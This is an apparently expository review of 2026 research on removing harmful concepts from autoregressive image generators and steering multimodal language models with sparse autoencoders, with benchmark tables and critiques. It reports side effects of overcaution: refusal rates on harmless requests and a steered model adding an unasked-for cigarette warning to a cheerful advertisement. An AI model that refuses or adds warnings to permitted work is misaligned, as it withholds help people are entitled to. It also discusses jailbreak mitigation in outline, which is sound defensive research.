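Image generators such as Janus and VILA-U create a picture by predicting a sequence of patch codes, one at a time. After each prediction, the system looks up the code's vector and feeds it back into the model. At the end, a decoder turns the sequence into pixels. According to *Uni-AdaVD* (2026), most methods for removing concepts from such generators fine-tune the model. *EAR* (2025), for example, fine-tunes Janus-Pro. *Safe Autoregressive Image Generation with Iterative Self-Improving Codebooks* instead edits only the table of code vectors.

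The generator first draws pictures from prompts that share one kind of harm, such as violence, and then judges which of its own pictures are harmful. For each prompt that led to a harmful picture, it writes a safe version that changes as little else as possible. The two prompts give two sequences of K codes. Looking up the vectors gives two tables with K rows each, A for the harmful prompt and B for the safe one. The method averages their differences over n pairs of prompts:

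$$E = \frac{(A_1 - B_1) + (A_2 - B_2) + \dots + (A_n - B_n)}{n}$$

Averaging should largely cancel out differences in background. But the subtraction compares patches at the same position, and two separately drawn pictures can have different layouts, so averaging also has to cancel out mismatches such as a wounded arm in one picture being compared with a piece of wall in the other.

*Singular value decomposition*, a standard way to find the main directions in a table of numbers, then gives perpendicular directions v₁, v₂, … in order of how much of E they account for. The method keeps the first k and removes them from every code e in the codebook, with λ setting the strength:

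$$e' = e - \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{k} (e \cdot v_j)\, v_j$$

Suppose the codebook contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7), and the harmful direction is (0, 1). With λ = 1, the codes become (1, 0), (0, 0) and (0.7, 0). The generator can still choose any of the three, but none has a component in the harmful direction. If the generator also used the second number to draw skin or red cloth, it loses that information too.

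A fine-tuning step on safe prompts and pictures therefore repairs the codebook. It projects every change onto directions in which E is close to zero, so it can't put back what the first step removed. In the example, it could change only the first number of each code. The cycle then repeats with more pairs. To remove several kinds of harm, the method combines their directions.

The researchers found that removing eight directions gave the best balance between safety and quality for sexual content. They don't state how many numbers the edited vectors have. The standard LlamaGen codes, on which they also tested the method, have only eight numbers each, so removing eight full directions would leave nothing. For LlamaGen, the edit presumably acts on longer vectors or uses fewer directions.

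### Results on Janus and VILA-U

The main test used I2P, a collection of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. The table shows the share of pictures that automatic detectors flagged before and after the edit. The last row gives FID, the counterpart of rFID for newly generated pictures.

| I2P category | Janus-Pro 1B | Janus-Pro 7B | VILA-U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 12% → 4% | 9% → 5% | 11% → 3% |
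| Violence | 39% → 21% | 32% → 18% | 34% → 16% |
| Hate | 38% → 19% | 28% → 18% | 33% → 20% |
| Self-harm | 40% → 23% | 36% → 19% | 41% → 20% |
| Illegal activity | 25% → 17% | 32% → 15% | 26% → 16% |
| Harassment | 31% → 15% | 23% → 14% | 30% → 16% |
| Shocking | 53% → 32% | 47% → 28% | 51% → 31% |
| FID (lower is better) | 68.8 → 70.7 | 67.9 → 68.3 | 69.7 → 69.9 |

The edit roughly halved most kinds of harm, with little change in FID. The FID figures come from only 1,000 captions, too few for small differences to mean much, but other measures also changed little. Janus's score for how well pictures match harmless prompts fell from 30.5 to 30.2, and its score on GenEval, which tests whether a picture contains the requested objects, fell from 0.64 to 0.62. Its score on questions about pictures also barely changed, but Janus uses a separate encoder to process input pictures, so editing its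 image codes should hardly affect that score.

Before the repair step, the score for matching harmless prompts had dropped to 26.1, so the "harmful" directions also carried information needed for ordinary pictures. After fine-tuning, other directions evidently carried most of that information. The paper doesn't report harm rates for the codebook before the repair, so it isn't clear whether some harm also returned.

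Much of the harmful content remained after editing. On Janus, the share of pictures flagged as violent fell from 39.8% to 20.5% after three rounds with 300 pairs in total, but only to 20.2% after two more rounds with another 200 pairs. Some violent content may lie outside the directions the method can find, or the detector may be flagging harmless pictures.

The edit changes directions that many codes share, rather than deleting individual harmful codes. That fits the finding from CORTEX that concepts spread over many patch codes. *VCE* (2025) makes the related point that a local patch takes up added safety information less well than a representation of the whole image. But the researchers didn't try deleting individual codes, so their results don't prove that this would fail. They also didn't try removing the same number of random directions, which would show how much of the effect is specific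 to the harmful ones. Fine-tuning the codebook directly, without any projection, lowered the share of sexual pictures only from 12.8% to 10.6% and worsened FID to 79.0.

### The generator as its own judge

Using the generator to label harmful pictures saves human labelling, but the average leaves out any harmful pictures it misses. On 500 pictures, its labels matched human ones 83% of the time for sexual content, 91% for violence, 89% for self-harm and 78% for shocking content. It missed between 10% and 19% of the pictures that people labelled harmful. On a different set of prompts, replacing its labels with human ones lowered the remaining hate speech from 12% to 10% and fraud from 17% to 14%, but made no difference for pornography.

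The detectors agreed with people less often than the generator did in the same comparison, at 68 to 83% of the time. If these detectors produced the I2P results, the measure of the edit's success is less reliable than the judgements used to make the edit.

The researchers built a codebook from violence prompts alone and tested it on blood, weapons, brutality and cruelty. The share of flagged pictures fell from 48% to 35% overall, about as much as for violence itself. These subcategories evidently share directions with violence, but they are so close to it that the test is only weak evidence of whether the edit would reduce less related harms, such as sexual content. It is safer for an operator to assume that each distinct kind of harm needs its own pairs.

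### Harm that arrives with the prompt

Editing a generator's codebook may mean intervening late in the generation process. In *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied generators that draw a picture at ten scales, from coarse to fine, predicting a grid of codes at each. For every layer, scale and grid position, they measured how strongly the words for a concept influenced the image patch through attention. They then replaced the concept with neutral words, such as "a person" for "The Batman", in the 5% of places where this influence was strongest.

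On the generator Infinity-8B, this edit reduced nudity detections on I2P from 211 to 55 and images flagged as violent from 1,282 to 251. It needed no training, but it worsened FID from 29.3 to 52.4 when removing nudity and to 46.2 when removing violence. Fine-tuning restricted to the same places left 75 nudity detections and 306 images flagged as violent, with FID close to 30. Jiang and colleagues report that they intercepted 94.7% of the target signal at the two coarsest scales, before the model had generated any fine detail.

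By this account, much of the harm comes from the prompt early in the process, and the codes chosen later only fill in the details. The codebook results are compatible with this account, since an edit can interrupt the process at more than one stage. But the attention measure tracks the words that name the concept, so it should be weaker on harm that the prompt doesn't name. The safe-codebook researchers were partly concerned with such harm, as when a request for a painting of a gorgeous woman produces nudity.

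### A dictionary built from captioned pictures

Models that answer in text need a different kind of edit. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Dictionary-Aligned Concept Control for Safeguarding Multimodal LLMs*, start from named concepts and use them to set up an SAE. They took 15,661 concepts from WordNet and retrieved over 400,000 captioned pictures to illustrate them. For each concept c, they ran the model on the 50 best-matching pictures with their captions and on 50 that matched poorly. The concept's direction is the difference between the average activations h at the last token:

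$$d_c = \mathbb{E}_{\text{matching}}[h] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{non-matching}}[h]$$

Luo and colleagues initialized the SAE's latents with these directions, then adjusted them through ordinary training. A larger model rated every concept as harmful or harmless. The researchers averaged the directions of the top-ranked harmful concepts into one vector and those of the top-ranked harmless concepts into another. They classified a trained latent as harmful if its cosine similarity with the harmful average was at least 0.89, and as harmless if its similarity with the harmless average met the same threshold.

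For the first 50 tokens of the answer, the system edits the model's activations in five layers. It cancels the contribution of every active harmful latent. It also adds every harmless latent at a fixed strength of 0.7, whatever the input. Because the system adds these changes to the original activation, the edit preserves the reconstruction error.

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The first two columns show how safe another model judged the answers to harmful requests, with borderline answers counting half. MMMU is a test of college-level questions about pictures.

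| Method | MM-SafetyBench | JailBreakV-28K | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 65.2% | 54.3% | 54.6% |
| Safety instruction in the prompt | 71.1% | 62.2% | 51.6% |
| Adding and subtracting 20 concept directions | 73.5% | 67.5% | 44.1% |
| Removing harmful concepts, no SAE | 84.0% | 75.2% | 49.6% |
| Full method with SAE | 98.4% | 84.1% | 52.1% |

On JailBreakV-28K, the full method also raised safety from 20.3% to 80.3% on LLaVA-1.6 and from 64.9% to 97.0% on InternVL3.5. MMMU scores fell by 1.5 and 4.3 points, respectively. The model refused 11% of harmless requests, up from 9%, compared with 22% under the safety instruction. The method added about 15% to the time per token. As a subtler side effect, the steered model in one of the paper's examples warns about the cigarettes in a picture before answering a request for a cheerful beach advertisement.

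These are large gains, but the comparison doesn't show that the SAE caused them. The method without an SAE only removes harmful concepts, while the full method also pushes towards harmless ones. Luo and colleagues found that a stronger push made answers safer and lowered the MMMU score, so the push explains at least part of the improvement. Starting the SAE from the concept directions mattered less. A TopK SAE with ordinary starting weights scored 82.2% on JailBreakV-28K, compared with 84.1% for the SAE that started from the concept directions.

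The labelling rule also limits what the results can show about where harmful latents lie. Any two latents with a similarity of at least 0.89 to the same average must have a similarity of at least 0.58 to each other, so a latent for fraud and one for gore would both count as harmful only if they pointed in broadly the same direction. The system starts from thousands of separate concepts but treats harm as one broad direction, so an operator couldn't use these labels to block fraud and allow gore. Luo and colleagues mention using several averages, which would help, but chose one to save computation.

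The names of individual latents are only partly convincing. On harmful requests, the most active latents were closest to concepts such as "aggressiveness" and "criminal record", but also to "franchise", "quotation" and "capitalization".

Safety improved in all 13 categories of one benchmark and all 16 of the other, using a dictionary built from general captions rather than from either benchmark. This is better evidence of breadth than the codebook study offers. But the larger model rated every concept, so the dictionary covered whatever kinds of harm its vocabulary contained. A stricter test would leave out every concept related to fraud, for example, and then measure safety on fraud.

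### Latents chosen by what they do

In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) chose latents without using their descriptions. They used ready-made SAEs on four text-only language models, aiming to stop *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get past a model's safety training. They compared the latents on the words of a harmful request when it stood alone and when the same words were part of a jailbreak. A statistical test over 2,020 such pairs identified the latents that shifted consistently.

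If Δᵢ is the average shift that would restore latent i to its value on the plain request, S is the set of chosen latents and α is the strength, the edit is

$$h' = h + \alpha \sum_{i \in S} \Delta_i\, d_i$$

The sum doesn't depend on the input, so an operator can calculate it once and discard the SAE. The edit then takes very little compute, but it shifts the model in the same way on harmless requests. The operator uses the dictionary only to choose the direction of that shift.

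Assogba and colleagues measured the side effects on knowledge, fluency and instruction-following. When they allowed none of these to drop by more than 10 points, safety rose from 53 to 70 out of 100 on Qwen2.5-7B and from 68 to 74 on Llama 3.1 8B. The same kind of steering computed from raw activations gave 57 and 67. On Gemma 2 9B, the two methods scored almost the same. Instruction-following dropped the most, by 7 to 9 points. With no limit on side effects, safety reached about 99 on every model, but fluency fell below 20, so the answers were safe mainly because they were barely readable. *REINS* (2026) similarly found that earlier SAE steering was either too weak or looked safe only because the output had become incoherent.

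A plain filter also did well here. Applying OpenAI's moderation service to the prompts raised safety to between 79 and 84 without changing the models, though the comparison doesn't include the filter's false alarms. Against an attack that adapts to the model, the filter reached only 36 to 39. The edit could achieve higher safety on all four models, but with a greater loss of usefulness.

The edit was built using five kinds of jailbreak and also worked on seven others. The harmful requests used to build and test the edit came from a random split of the same two collections, so the study tested new attacks but not new categories of harm.

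For Llama, the researchers looked up the descriptions of the 25 highest-ranked latents. The first concerned legal limits on free speech, which is related to harmful requests. Others concerned health-conscious drinks, Java classes, circular shapes and the German word "aus", and four had no recorded activations to describe. Anyone choosing latents by their descriptions would have passed over nearly all of them, and an auditor reading the list could not tell that the edit was about harmful requests.

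The descriptions may be wrong, because they come from general text on which these latents rarely fire. But the latents may also not represent harm. Nineteen of the 25 went completely silent inside jailbreaks, and their average values on the plain requests were nearly identical, between 10.7 and 11.2. This uniformity suggests a common cause, possibly just that the request no longer comes at the start of the prompt. Repeating the comparison with harmless requests inside harmless surrounding text would help to settle this. Until then, the study is good evidence that latents can supply a useful steering direction, but weak evidence that those particular latents represent harm.

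### Harm that a model shows but an edit can't isolate

An SAE can make harmful content easy to detect without making it easy to remove. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification*, studied picture-text pairs that are harmful only in combination. They trained SAEs on two vision-language models, LlavaGuard and Qwen3.5-9B, and ranked latents by how much their response to the pair differed from their responses to the picture alone and the text alone.

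On LlavaGuard, deleting 5% of the ranked latents cut a classifier's estimate that the input was harmful in this way from 87% to zero. But the classifier reads the same latents, so this mainly shows that it relied on them. Suppressing a single latent also made harmless inputs look openly harmful to the classifier. Suppressing four to eight removed the harmful signal without changing the label of harmless inputs, but suppressing more affected harmless inputs again.

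The effect on LlavaGuard's answers was much smaller. Park and colleagues removed the chosen directions while the model answered 200 harmful pairs from a different benchmark. The share of harmful answers fell from 95.5% to 92.0% according to one judge (7 fewer answers) and from 91.0% to 83.5% according to another (15 fewer). They measured no damage to its answers on 200 harmless pairs. The runtime edit was weaker than the deletion, and later layers may have offset the change in one layer.

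On Qwen3.5, a classifier reading the raw activations correctly identified the type of input 88% of the time, but no edit the researchers tried removed the harm signal without also affecting harmless inputs. The classifier was just as confident when the picture was missing, so it had mostly learned to recognise suspicious text. An operator who saw only its accuracy could easily conclude that the model represents the dangerous combination of picture and text at that layer, and that an edit there would remove it.
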